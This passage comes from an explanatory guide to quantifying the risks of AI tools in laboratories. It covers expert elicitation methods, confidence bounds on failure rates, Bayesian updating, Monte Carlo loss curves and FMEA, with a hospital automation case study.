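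Consensus is a doubtful goal for risk analysis, because the laboratory needs to know if the panel remains split between 5 errors and 80. The European Food Safety Authority's version of Delphi suits risk analysis better. Panellists give their estimates as probability distributions in a fixed number of rounds, and the analyst combines these distributions mathematically without requiring agreement.

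### IDEA

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It keeps Delphi's private estimates but lets the panellists talk to each other between two rounds.

In the first round, the panellists investigate the question on their own. If the quantity is the number of wrong quantities in the next 1,000 reviewed drafts, each of them answers four questions:

1. What is the lowest number that is plausible?
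2. What is the highest number that is plausible?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

The order matters because people who start with a best estimate tend to stay close to it, while those who start with the extremes have to think about what could make the number very low or very high. Hemming and colleagues also cite evidence that experts are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level. The scale starts at 50% because anyone less confident than that would believe the truth is more likely to lie outside their range than inside.

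Because the confidence levels differ, the analyst converts all ranges to the same level, usually 80% or 90%. Suppose that a panellist answers 5, 40, 15 and 60%. To get an 80% range, the analyst stretches the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80/60:

lower end: 15 − (15 − 5) × 80/60 = 1.7

upper end: 15 + (40 − 15) × 80/60 = 48.3

This rough conversion makes the ranges comparable on a chart, and panellists who disagree with the result can correct it in the second round. For a single event, such as an injury next year, panellists give only their lowest, highest and best estimates of its probability, because few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

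In the discussion, the panellists see everyone's ranges without names. The facilitator asks what could explain the high and low ones and makes sure that nobody dominates. The panellists share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, but they don't have to agree. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant in which the group also looks for reasons why the event might or might not happen. After the discussion, everyone gives a second private estimate, and the analyst averages the lowest, best and highest values across the panel.

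An example from Hemming and colleagues shows how much discussion can change a panel's estimate. A panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the remaining guess was high enough to raise the average to 10.16. After the discussion, three experts, including the outlier, changed their estimates, and the average fell to 0.32. The true value was 0.14, so the first-round average was more than 70 times the true value.

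The guides differ on when to hand out background information. Hemming and colleagues hold it back until the discussion, so that the experts begin with their own reasoning. Jiang and colleagues send a file of evidence before the workshop to save time. For an AI tool, there is a good reason to wait, because the file will probably contain the supplier's accuracy figure, which would strongly anchor the experts' estimates.

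In the experience of Jiang and colleagues, 15 minutes is generally enough to discuss two quantities. At that rate, discussing 20 quantities takes two and a half hours, in addition to the time experts spend on their private estimates. Preparation takes between two weeks and four months. A laboratory could hardly do this for every use of a chatbot, but it could do it for an agent that is about to control its most expensive instruments.

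### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA normally weight every panellist's answers equally. The statistician Roger Cooke developed a procedure that weights experts by their performance on a test. The experts answer the laboratory's questions and also seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but they do not. For each question, they usually give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

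These values divide the possible answers into four ranges. If an expert's percentages are right, 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% in the highest. The table compares two invented experts on ten seed questions.

| Where the true answer falls | Expected in ten | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
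| Between the 5% and 50% values | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Between the 50% and 95% values | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |

Expert A is overconfident, since six of the ten true answers fall outside a range that should contain nine of them. The calibration score expresses this as a number. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula

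C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ)),

where N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true answers in range k, and pₖ is the expected share. The sum is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart. χ²₃ is a random variable with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of ranges. C is therefore roughly the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's percentages are right.

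For expert A, the calculation is

2 × 10 × [0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05)] = 15.0,

which gives C ≈ 0.002. For expert B, an empty range counts as zero, so the calculation is

2 × 10 × [0 + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05)] = 1.5,

which gives C ≈ 0.68.

An expert could score well on calibration with ranges too wide to be useful. The information score guards against this. For each seed question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains the true answer and all the experts' values, and extends it by 10% on each side. The score is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ), averaged over the questions, where rₖ is the share of the interval that range k covers.

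Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 100 and expert B answers 10, 20 and 30. These answers split the interval into four ranges, which take up 10%, 10%, 10% and 70% of it, and the score is 1.19. If expert A answers 15, 20 and 25, the gap between the lowest and highest answers is half as wide, but the score rises only to 1.79. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, on a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, calls this property slowness, meaning that large changes in an expert's values affect the score only modestly.

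An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. If these information scores hold for all ten questions, expert B gets 0.68 × 1.19 = 0.81 and expert A gets 0.0018 × 1.79 = 0.003. Expert B then has 99.6% of the weight. The analyst can also give no weight to experts whose calibration is below a cut-off. Analysts usually choose the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score when they treat the panel as one more expert.

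Real weights can be nearly as unequal. *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies* lists the scores of 27 teachers who estimated contacts in English primary schools during the COVID-19 pandemic. One teacher's weight was 0.215, about 180 times another's weight of 0.0012, although the second teacher had the higher information score. Supporters see this as rewarding people who know the limits of their knowledge. But a few answers to seed questions can also leave most of a panel with almost no influence, even though the laboratory chose the panel for its variety.

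Good seed questions are hard for a laboratory to find. Soares and colleagues report that, for forecasts of antibiotic resistance, the analysts could ask about resistance rates in earlier years. A laboratory could use test results that the panel has not seen, error counts from its own records of manual work, or published results for similar tools. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite one estimate that more than ten seed questions are probably necessary, and another that ten can't show whether an expert is calibrated. Hanea and colleagues add that judging experts on the probabilities of single events takes many more seed questions than judging them on quantities, which is a good reason to ask for errors per 1,000 drafts.

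The seed questions should also cover a mix of tools, tasks and human errors. If all ten are about the same chatbot, and it turns out to be far better than anyone could have expected, most of the true error counts will fall in everyone's lowest range. A well-calibrated expert then gets a very poor score because of one surprise. In simulations by Calleo, a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when the seed questions were related. Calleo proposes a correction that counts related questions as fewer independent ones. In three social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions counted as only 11 to 13 independent ones.

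### SHELF and the agreed distribution

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a panel of experts agrees on one probability distribution. Its developers, Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley, offer documents, templates and free software on the SHELF website. The experts first give their judgements privately, and the analyst fits a distribution to each expert's judgements. The group then discusses the differences. Because real agreement may be impossible, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The group settles on a distribution that represents this view, which panellists can accept without giving up their own.

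Soares and colleagues think that SHELF may suit subjects with little evidence, where experts can learn from each other. They also warn that seeking consensus can make the final distribution too narrow, and that group discussion can introduce biases. If a professor dominates the last half hour, the panel loses much of the benefit of the private round. SHELF's developers believe that an untrained facilitator can run a competent session by following the documents carefully. Soares and colleagues call for an experienced facilitator, which seems wiser when some panellists work for others on the panel.

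### Pooling the estimates

Unless the panel agrees on a distribution, the analyst has to combine the estimates by a rule, and the rule can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose that three panellists put the chance of a harmful error in an AI-drafted protocol at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The arithmetic mean is

(0.1% + 1% + 10%) / 3 = 3.7%.

The geometric mean, the cube root of the product, is

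(0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.01, or 1%.

A full geometric pool also rescales the result so that the chances of an error and of no error add up to 100%, but here that only changes the result to 1.03%.

The arithmetic mean is defensible if the panellists have different accounts of how the tool fails and the laboratory can't tell which is right. If each account has a one-in-three chance of being correct, the probability that the next draft contains a harmful error is the mean of the three estimates, 3.7%. The pessimist's estimate has the most influence on this figure, and it should, because most of the expected harm comes from the possibility that the pessimist is right.

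The geometric mean makes sense if all three panellists are roughly estimating the same rate from much the same evidence, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It averages their estimates on a scale where each step is a factor of ten. Its main weakness is how it handles zeros. Williams and colleagues point out that if one panellist says the error is impossible, the pooled probability is zero whatever the others say.

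Ranges raise a similar problem. Suppose one panellist expects 1 to 3 errors per 1,000 drafts and another expects 20 to 40. Averaging the ends of the ranges, as IDEA does, gives 10.5 to 21.5, which mostly covers numbers that neither panellist expects. An arithmetic pool of their full distributions keeps both possibilities. If both panellists regard anything outside their range as impossible, a geometric pool gives every value a probability of zero. Averaging the ends is quick and easy to explain, so it is reasonable when the ranges overlap. An analyst who finds two separate groups should instead pool the distributions or report the groups separately.

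The choice between the arithmetic and geometric mean can change a decision. With 500 drafts a year and a loss of €400 per harmful error, the expected annual loss is about €7,400 using the arithmetic mean and €2,000 using the geometric mean. An extra check that costs €4,000 a year and catches every error would therefore pay for itself only if the arithmetic mean is used. The laboratory should choose the rule before it sees the estimates, and keep the three original estimates next to the pooled estimate.

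## The case for estimating risk from data

Three panellists who estimate a tool's error rate at 0.1%, 1% and 10% may not be able to settle their disagreement by discussion. If the laboratory then checks 200 drafts and finds errors in four of them, the lowest and highest estimates become very hard to defend. The main advantage of an estimate in real units is that data can show it to be wrong. For example, 40 errors in the next 500 drafts would refute a forecast of 2%, whereas it is unclear how many errors would refute a rating of "unlikely".

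Estimates in real units can also be added and compared. If a chatbot's mistakes waste 30 hours of a group's work a year and a faulty freezer alarm wastes 12, the group can compare the total of 42 hours with the time that new checks would take. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, argues that numbers let managers rank safety measures by cost-effectiveness and see where one more day of work would reduce the risk most. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, add that splitting a risk into steps and estimating each one shows which step most needs a control.

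*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) describes statistics as the science of handling data and probability as the science of handling the lack of it. On this view, a laboratory can estimate the risk of a new AI tool despite the usual objection that the tool has produced too little data. If it has few records, it should give a wide range, which is still more informative than no estimate.

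### What to count

The simplest data come from checking the tool's outputs. Someone compares a random sample of its drafts with correct answers and records how many they checked and how many were wrong. The sample has to be random because people choosing for themselves tend to check the drafts that look odd.

The laboratory can estimate how many errors reviewers miss, which a log of the errors they found does not record, by planting known errors in some drafts. Reviewers are not told which drafts, and any planted errors they miss are removed before the drafts reach the bench. Suppose reviewers miss 6 of 40 planted errors, or 15%. If they also caught 17 real errors during the year, the drafts probably contained about 17/0.85 = 20. This estimate works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones.

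Near misses are errors that somebody caught before they did harm. If colleagues catch nine errors in ten, there will be nine near misses for every error that gets through, so a log of near misses accumulates entries much faster than a log of accidents. Paté-Cornell cites BP's 2010 accident in the Gulf of Mexico as a warning. Several near misses came before the blowout, and the crew hoped that the well would hold because it had not yet failed catastrophically.

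Instrument logs automatically record the number of runs, operating hours and aborted steps, which are denominators that are easy to forget. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines AI developers' published results and notes that a 0% reported without a denominator or a rounding rule may not mean zero events. A laboratory should ask its supplier how many tests an accuracy figure is based on.

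### From a count to a failure rate

Four errors in 200 drafts give an estimated rate of 4/200 = 2%. This is the binomial estimate, which assumes that every draft has the same chance of an error and that errors are independent. The true rate could be quite different, and the exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, shows by how much. Its upper limit is the rate at which four or fewer errors would have only a 2.5% chance, and its lower limit is the rate at which four or more would have only a 2.5% chance:

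P(X ≤ 4 if p = 5.04%) = 0.025

P(X ≥ 4 if p = 0.55%) = 0.025

The 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. If the laboratory used this rule for many tools, its intervals would contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. With 20 errors in 1,000 drafts, the estimate is still 2%, but the interval narrows to between 1.2% and 3.1%.

Many analysts use a quicker formula based on the normal distribution, 2% ± 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98/200), which here gives 0.1% to 3.9%. The upper end is too low. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of AI models whose true accuracy they knew, and found that the formula usually gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests. Even with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. After a perfect score, the interval has zero width, which would mean the tool could never fail.

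The bootstrap, which draws new samples from the existing results, has the same problem, because it can't produce a failure that isn't in the data. In simulations of pass-or-fail tests in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true value about 83% of the time overall and 69% of the time with 15 items. Wilson intervals, which use another formula made for proportions, contained it about 95% of the time in both cases.

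Bowyer and colleagues also prefer the Wilson interval to the exact one, which they consider wider than necessary. For four errors in 200, the Wilson interval runs from 0.8% to 5.0%. The difference hardly matters here, and the exact interval seems a fair choice for a safety decision because it is slightly cautious and guarantees coverage.

### When every test succeeds

If a tool passes all its tests, the estimated failure rate is zero, which nobody should believe. A better question is how high the rate could be without making the clean result very surprising. With a failure rate p, the chance of n clean tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper 95% bound:

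p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a tool passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. The 3 is the negative of the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996, rounded. After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, reports that it takes 29 tests without a failure to bound the failure rate below 10%, 299 to bound it below 1% and 2,995 to bound it below 0.1%. Showing that a rate is very low takes too many tests to be practical. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a rate below one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure.

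The same paper describes how to reduce the number of tests by proving that some cases cannot fail and testing only the rest. Suppose ordinary software recalculates every standard dilution and reliably blocks wrong ones, but can't handle 10% of drafts. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of all drafts are wrong, the laboratory then needs to show that fewer than 1 in 100 are wrong among that 10%. This takes about 300 tests without an error, instead of 3,000.

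Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change anyone's mind. A run of 520 clean tests is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so it is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it is almost no help in distinguishing between rates that low.

Harder tests can compensate for a small number of tests. If a tool with a certain weakness would fail a challenge 90% of the time and a sound tool only 10% of the time, the sound tool is nine times as likely to pass. By Kaur's calculation, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to distinguish the tools equally well if their failure rates were 0.1% and 0.05%. A laboratory might therefore include protocols with awkward units or unusual stock concentrations. These tests can reveal a weakness efficiently, but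 the failure rate on them is not the failure rate on everyday work.

### Repeated prompts

The rule of three assumes independent tests. Suppose that the 300 clean tests were really 30 tasks run ten times each. A tool that gets a dilution right once will probably get it right again, so the later runs add less information. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, the tests are worth

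300 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) = 54.5

independent ones. The upper bound rises from 1% to 1 − 0.05^(1/54.5) = 5.3%. If all runs of a task always agreed, the 300 tests would be worth only 30, and the bound would be 9.5%.

A test with no failures can't show which correlation is right, because the correlation is calculated from failures. The laboratory can use a value from earlier tests or report the most cautious bound. In its test for false alarms, *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) bases its safety claim on the more cautious bound of 13.9%, from 0 events in 20 independent components, rather than the 5.4% that a finer count of 0 in 54 would have given.

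Groups of related questions have a similar effect. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) analyses results on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so the questions provided roughly as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The paper also shows that repeating questions has a limited benefit. In an example where the tool's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, but even unlimited repeats cut it by only two-thirds, whereas adding new tasks can keep reducing it.

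Repeats are more useful if the laboratory cares only about a fixed list of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a test from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The laboratory needs the first estimate for a robot that will run the same 30 protocols every week, and the second for a chatbot that will answer whatever staff type next month. The second estimate needs a wider interval because the chatbot's future questions will differ from those in the test.

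*evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that computes intervals and comparisons from a table of individual test results. However, Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction for related questions still gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests. They recommend a Bayesian model in which every task has its own success rate.

### Forecasting failures that the tests did not show

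Repeated runs can also help estimate rare risks, because a prompt that looks safe in one run may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous answer in another. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this chance for each prompt in a small test set, then uses the ten highest values to forecast the highest chance in a much larger set.

The forecast relies on the highest risk rising in a regular pattern as the number of prompts grows. Suppose that the riskiest prompt in 100 has a chance of 10⁻⁶ of producing a dangerous step, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The magnitude of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will have a chance of 10^(−2.67), or about 1 in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 a chance of about 1 in 60.

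Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a tenfold error can still change a decision. The method also assumes that prompts in use resemble those in the test, and the ten highest values it uses depend partly on luck. A supplier can probably apply the method more easily than a small research group can, because it needs many runs of each prompt or access to the model's internal probabilities.

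### Incidents over time

For instruments, it is often easier to count failures per hour or per year than per use. If incidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the number in a given period follows a Poisson distribution. After k incidents in a time T, the estimated rate is k/T, and the exact 95% interval runs from

χ²(0.025; 2k) / 2T to χ²(0.975; 2k + 2) / 2T,

where χ²(q; d) is the value below which a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom falls with probability q. If an AI-controlled robot has three collisions in 1,500 operating hours, the estimate is 2 per 1,000 hours and the interval runs from 0.4 to 5.8.

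With no incidents, the lower limit is zero and the one-sided upper bound is again about 3/T. Six months without an incident are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about six incidents a year.

The assumption of a constant rate needs checking. Paté-Cornell cites earthquake records from around Fukushima, which go back to 840 and show that very large earthquakes have become more frequent. The estimated risk to a nuclear plant there depends on whether the analyst assumes a constant or a rising rate. An AI tool's incident rate may change between model versions, so the laboratory should record the version with every incident and keep a separate count for each.

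### Updating an earlier estimate

New counts don't have to replace what a laboratory already believes. The beta-binomial rule combines the two. A beta distribution expresses beliefs about a failure rate with two numbers, a and b, which act roughly like a failures and b successes that the laboratory has already seen. After k failures in n new tests,

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k),

and the average estimate is (a + k)/(a + b + n).

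Suppose a panel expects an error rate of 5%, and the laboratory gives this opinion the weight of 20 drafts, which corresponds to a Beta(1, 19) prior. After four errors in 200 drafts, the posterior is Beta(5, 215), with a mean of 2.3% and 95% of the probability between 0.7% and 4.6%. The laboratory can also say there is a 21% probability that the rate is above 3%. An ordinary confidence interval does not support a probability statement like this, although people often read one that way.

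The estimate depends heavily on the weight given to the prior. If the supplier reports 5 errors in 5,000 tests, and the laboratory counts each of those tests as equal to one of its own drafts, the posterior average is (5 + 4)/(5,000 + 200) = 0.17%, less than a tenth of the rate in the laboratory's own drafts. But if the supplier's 0.1% applied to those drafts, the chance of four or more errors in 200 would be about 1 in 18,000. The supplier almost certainly tested something different from what the laboratory does, so its figure deserves much less weight. Bowyer and colleagues avoid the issue by starting from Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally plausible.

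### Multiplying out a chain of steps

A wrong quantity spoils a batch only at the end of a chain of events. The probability of the whole chain is

P(error) × P(missed, given an error) × P(batch spoiled, given a missed error).

Suppose the laboratory found errors in 4 of 200 drafts, and reviewers missed 6 of 40 deliberately planted errors. Suppose also that 20 wrong quantities reached the bench in earlier years, and 8 of them spoiled a batch. The chance of a spoiled batch per draft is then 0.02 × 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.0012. With 500 drafts a year, the expected number of spoiled batches is 0.6 a year.

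The word "given" is easy to overlook when there are two checks. If a colleague misses 15% of errors and a software check misses 10%, multiplying gives 1.5%, but only if the misses are unrelated. Both might overlook errors in the same supplementary table. Without evidence of independence, *R-BED* uses the bounds

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(a, b),

where a and b are the two miss rates. In this case, both checks could miss anything from 0% to 10% of errors. The laboratory can settle the question by running the same seeded errors past both checks and counting those that get through.

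### Carrying the uncertainty through

The estimate of 0.6 batches is based on three small samples. Multiplying the upper limits of the three exact intervals, 5.0%, 29.8% and 63.9%, gives 4.8 batches a year. That is too pessimistic, because the three rates are unlikely to all be near their upper limits.

Monte Carlo simulation avoids this. With Beta(1, 1) as the starting point for each rate, the computer draws an error rate from Beta(5, 197), a miss rate from Beta(7, 35) and a spoilage rate from Beta(9, 13). It multiplies the three rates by 500 drafts and repeats this thousands of times. The average is 0.84 batches a year, and 95% of the results lie between about 0.2 and 2.2. The average is above 0.6 because Beta(1, 1) raises low rates estimated from small samples. Where the laboratory has no counts for a step, it can draw from an expert panel's distribution instead.

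Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise ones. A fair summary of this simulation's result is "probably somewhere between one batch in five years and two a year". The figure of 0.84 is useful mainly for further calculations.

### Reading a loss exceedance curve

A loss exceedance curve shows the chance of losing at least a given amount in a year, which an average does not. To build one, the analyst extends the simulation so that, for each set of rates, it also randomly draws the number of batches spoiled that year and multiplies it by €400. The height of the curve at €800 is the share of simulated years with a loss of €800 or more. Kaplan and Garrick build the curve by hand. They sort scenarios from least to most damaging and add up the probabilities, starting with the most damaging.

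The table gives four points on three such curves. The last column adds the rare failure described earlier, in which one draft in 10,000 ruins an €8,000 detector.

| Loss in a year | Batches, rates fixed at the best estimates | Batches, rates uncertain | Batches and detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| €400 or more | 45% | 52% | 54% |
| €800 or more | 12% | 21% | 25% |
| €1,600 or more | 0.3% | 3% | 7% |
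| €8,000 or more | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5% |

When the simulation treats the rates as exactly known, a loss above €1,600 looks about eight times less likely than when it includes their uncertainty. In the last column, the chance of exceeding a given loss falls only from 7% at €1,600 to 5% at €8,000, because almost all the risk of a loss above €1,600 comes from the detector. Doubling a reserve of €1,600 would hardly help, but a physical guard on the detector might reduce the risk.

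The same estimates can be used to judge whether a control is worth its cost. The average loss is about €340 a year from batches and €400 from the detector, or €740 in total. Having a second reader spend ten minutes on each of 500 drafts would take 83 hours and cost about €3,300 at €40 an hour. This would cost more than it saved even if the reader caught every error. A software check that costs €300 a year and prevents half of both losses would save €370, or €70 after its cost. A group that could not afford to replace the detector might reasonably spend more on controls than these averages would justify.

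No list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding an "other" category with its own probability, and they point out that there is always some evidence about it, since none of the unlisted events has happened yet. If 500 independent runs pass without an unlisted accident, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.6% per run on the rate of such accidents. It is harder to estimate how much damage one would do.

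### Six levels of treating uncertainty

Some uses of an AI tool do not warrant a simulation. *Uncertainties in risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 1996) distinguishes six levels of treating uncertainty, numbered 0 to 5. The table applies them to the spoiled batches.

| Level | What the analyst gives | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A list of hazards | A draft may contain a wrong quantity |
| 1 | The worst case | All 500 drafts spoil a batch |
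| 2 | A plausible upper bound | 4.8 batches a year |
| 3 | A best estimate | 0.6 batches a year |
| 4 | One risk curve | 52% chance of at least one spoiled batch, 21% of at least two |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | The chance of at least one is 16% if the true rates are low and 89% if they are high |

Level 0 is enough when a control costs almost nothing, because the laboratory should adopt it without further analysis. Level 1 can settle a decision if even the worst case is tolerable. Level 3 is the most tempting level to stop at and often the least safe, because a single number doesn't show the bad years or how weak the data are.

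Level 5 separates chance from ignorance. Here the 52% mostly reflects ignorance of the rates, so more data could change the decision. In the simulation, about half of the uncertainty (the variance of the logarithm of the result) comes from the tool's error rate, about 30% from the reviewers' miss rate and the rest from the chance that a missed error spoils a batch. The laboratory should therefore start its data collection by checking more drafts.

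## The case for combining the methods

Checking more of a tool's output narrows the estimate of its error rate, but some of the events that lead to harm are too rare to estimate by counting. Suppose that an AI agent runs a pipetting robot 2,000 times a year. Tests found errors in 20 of 1,000 of the agent's programs (2%), and the simulation that checks each program missed 30 of 200 planted errors (15%). About 0.3% of runs, or six a year, would then reach the robot with an error. Most would waste some reagent, but one could drive the robot's arm into an €8,000 detector. To show from records alone that fewer than 0.5% of these faulty runs end in a collision, the laboratory would need about 600 faulty runs without a collision, by the rule of three, which would take about 100 years.

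An engineer who knows the arm's reach and speed can say something useful about collisions today. A laboratory that combines methods would ask a small panel for this one probability and take the other two from its tests. If the panel's best estimate is 0.5%, the expected number of collisions is

2,000 × 0.02 × 0.15 × 0.005 = 0.03 a year,

or about one in 33 years. If the panel considers anything from 0.1% to 3% plausible, the answer lies between one in 170 years and one in six. The panel's range is thirtyfold, far wider than the uncertainty in either tested rate. More tests of the agent's programs would therefore hardly help, while an hour with the robot's manufacturer might.

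The argument for combining the methods is that a risk is a chain of steps and the evidence differs from one step to the next. Tests can show that a panel was wrong, but only about things somebody has tested. A panel can make an estimate for a step that nobody has observed, but its procedure can't show whether the estimate is right. Some steps need no estimate because a rule can apply instead, such as one requiring a safety review for every use in which a robot arm could hit a person.

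Combining the methods also saves effort. The laboratory can quickly sort its uses of AI tools with a risk matrix, then reserve expert panels and testing for the three or four uses where a better estimate could change a decision.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) can use all of this evidence. For each failure, the team notes the causes, effects and existing checks, then multiplies scores for severity, occurrence and detection to get a risk priority number (RPN). The severity score could come from a panel, the occurrence score from a log, and the detection score from a test with planted errors. In effect, the RPN adds detection to a risk matrix as a third axis. The team deals with the failures with the highest RPNs first, changes the process and scores it again. Suppose a wrong quantity in an AI-drafted protocol scores 3 for severity, 4 for occurrence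 and 4 for detection, for an RPN of 48. Software that flags the error at once might lower the detection score to 1 and the RPN to 12.

An RPN means little outside the laboratory that set the scales. With scores from 1 to 5, it can reach 125. A hospital in Shenzhen treats 50 and above as high risk, while a Korean hospital described in *Development and Application of Computerized Risk Registry and Management Tool* (Chang, Yoo and Kim, 2021) starts at 20. With scores from 1 to 10, the maximum is 1,000. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy* looked further at failures that scored 100 or more, partly because this left a manageable number.

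The Korean laboratory also combined its FMEA with a log of actual failures. In 2020 it registered 71 possible failures and 32 that had happened, according to the paper's table (the abstract swaps the two numbers). A team can use such a register to see which predicted failures occur and which actual failures nobody predicted. Reporting was voluntary, so when the urinalysis unit ran more than 150,000 tests and reported two cases, that may reflect either careful work or a reluctance to report.

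Another way to combine methods is to divide the scoring. *Review of current incidents and risk calculations* (Gay, Pope and colleagues, 2021) describes a programme for Australasian pathology laboratories in which a central committee sets the severity of each type of incident, and each laboratory sets the probability and detection scores for its own work. An earlier version used fixed scores for severity and detection, so a laboratory that put more effort into finding incidents saw its calculated risk rise. In the new version, replacing a visual check for spoiled blood samples with an automatic one lowers the score from 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 (the paper misprints this as 16) to 4 × 2 × 1 = 8. With fixed scores, a research group that starts checking its chatbot's drafts could also see its calculated risk rise, because it will log more errors even if the chatbot has not become worse.

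### Three automated lines in Shenzhen

The fullest example of a combined analysis in a laboratory comes from Peking University Shenzhen Hospital. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Qualitative–Quantitative FMEA Model for Risk Management in Clinical Laboratory Automation*, studied three automated lines that test patients' samples. The lines use tracks, centrifuges, analysers and software, but not generative AI. The three lines, built by Roche, Abbott and Beckman, handled about 121,000, 491,000 and 830,000 samples a year.

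The team had 11 members: five senior laboratory technologists, three equipment engineers, two quality managers and an IT specialist. They looked for failures in every phase, from sample collection to the report, and scored them on these scales.

| Score | Severity | Occurrence (events a year) | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More work or cost | 0.2 to under 1 | Easy after simple training, or an automatic alert in real time |
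| 2 | Delayed results or routine treatment | 1 to under 4 | Possible after routine training |
| 3 | Repeat sampling, a wrong result or a delay in important emergency care | 4 to under 12 | Takes repeated training and skill, special instruments or manual data analysis |
| 4 | Misdiagnosis, wrong treatment or a delay in critical emergency care | 12 to under 52 | Takes extensive training and strong professional skills |
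| 5 | Threat to the patient's life | 52 or more | Difficult with current methods |

To score occurrence, the team used the laboratory's information system, equipment logs and quality-control records where these had data. For risks that were hard to quantify, it used questionnaires and the panel's judgement, and put the answers on the same scale. Risks with an RPN of 50 or more required immediate correction, those from 25 to 49 required closer monitoring, and those below 25 required routine management.

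The first round used data from July 2022 to June 2023. Of 62 combinations of a failure and a line, 15 were rated high risk. The hospital then installed a pneumatic tube system to bring samples to the Abbott and Beckman lines, and dashboards that show delays and faults on all three lines. Smart refrigerators now track the temperature and expiry date of reagents. On the Beckman line, software monitors patients' results for signs that an analyser is drifting. Staff also practised for software failures, and the laboratory added automatic retests for results that drugs or antibodies might have distorted.

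The team scored the 15 high risks again with data from 2024. Multiplying the published scores gives these RPNs before and after the changes.

| Failure | Roche | Abbott | Beckman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late arrival of samples | 60 → 20 | 60 → 15 | 60 → 20 |
| Failed quality control | not high | not high | 80 → 40 |
| Hardware failure | 60 → 16 | 60 → 20 | 80 → 25 |
| Software failure | 75 → 15 | 60 → 30 | 60 → 15 |
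| Expired or badly stored reagents | 60 → 24 | 60 → 24 | 75 → 30 |
| Result that doesn't fit the patient's condition | not high | 60 → 40 | 80 → 40 |

Nine of the 15 risks are now low and six are medium. With the Korean hospital's cut-off of 20, 11 of the 15 would still be high, although the hospital's scales differ slightly.

The counts the scores were based on also improved. Late samples fell from 11.5% to 5.7% on the Roche line, 2.3% on the Abbott line and 2.1% on the Beckman line. Failed quality controls on the Beckman line fell from 801 to 550 a year.

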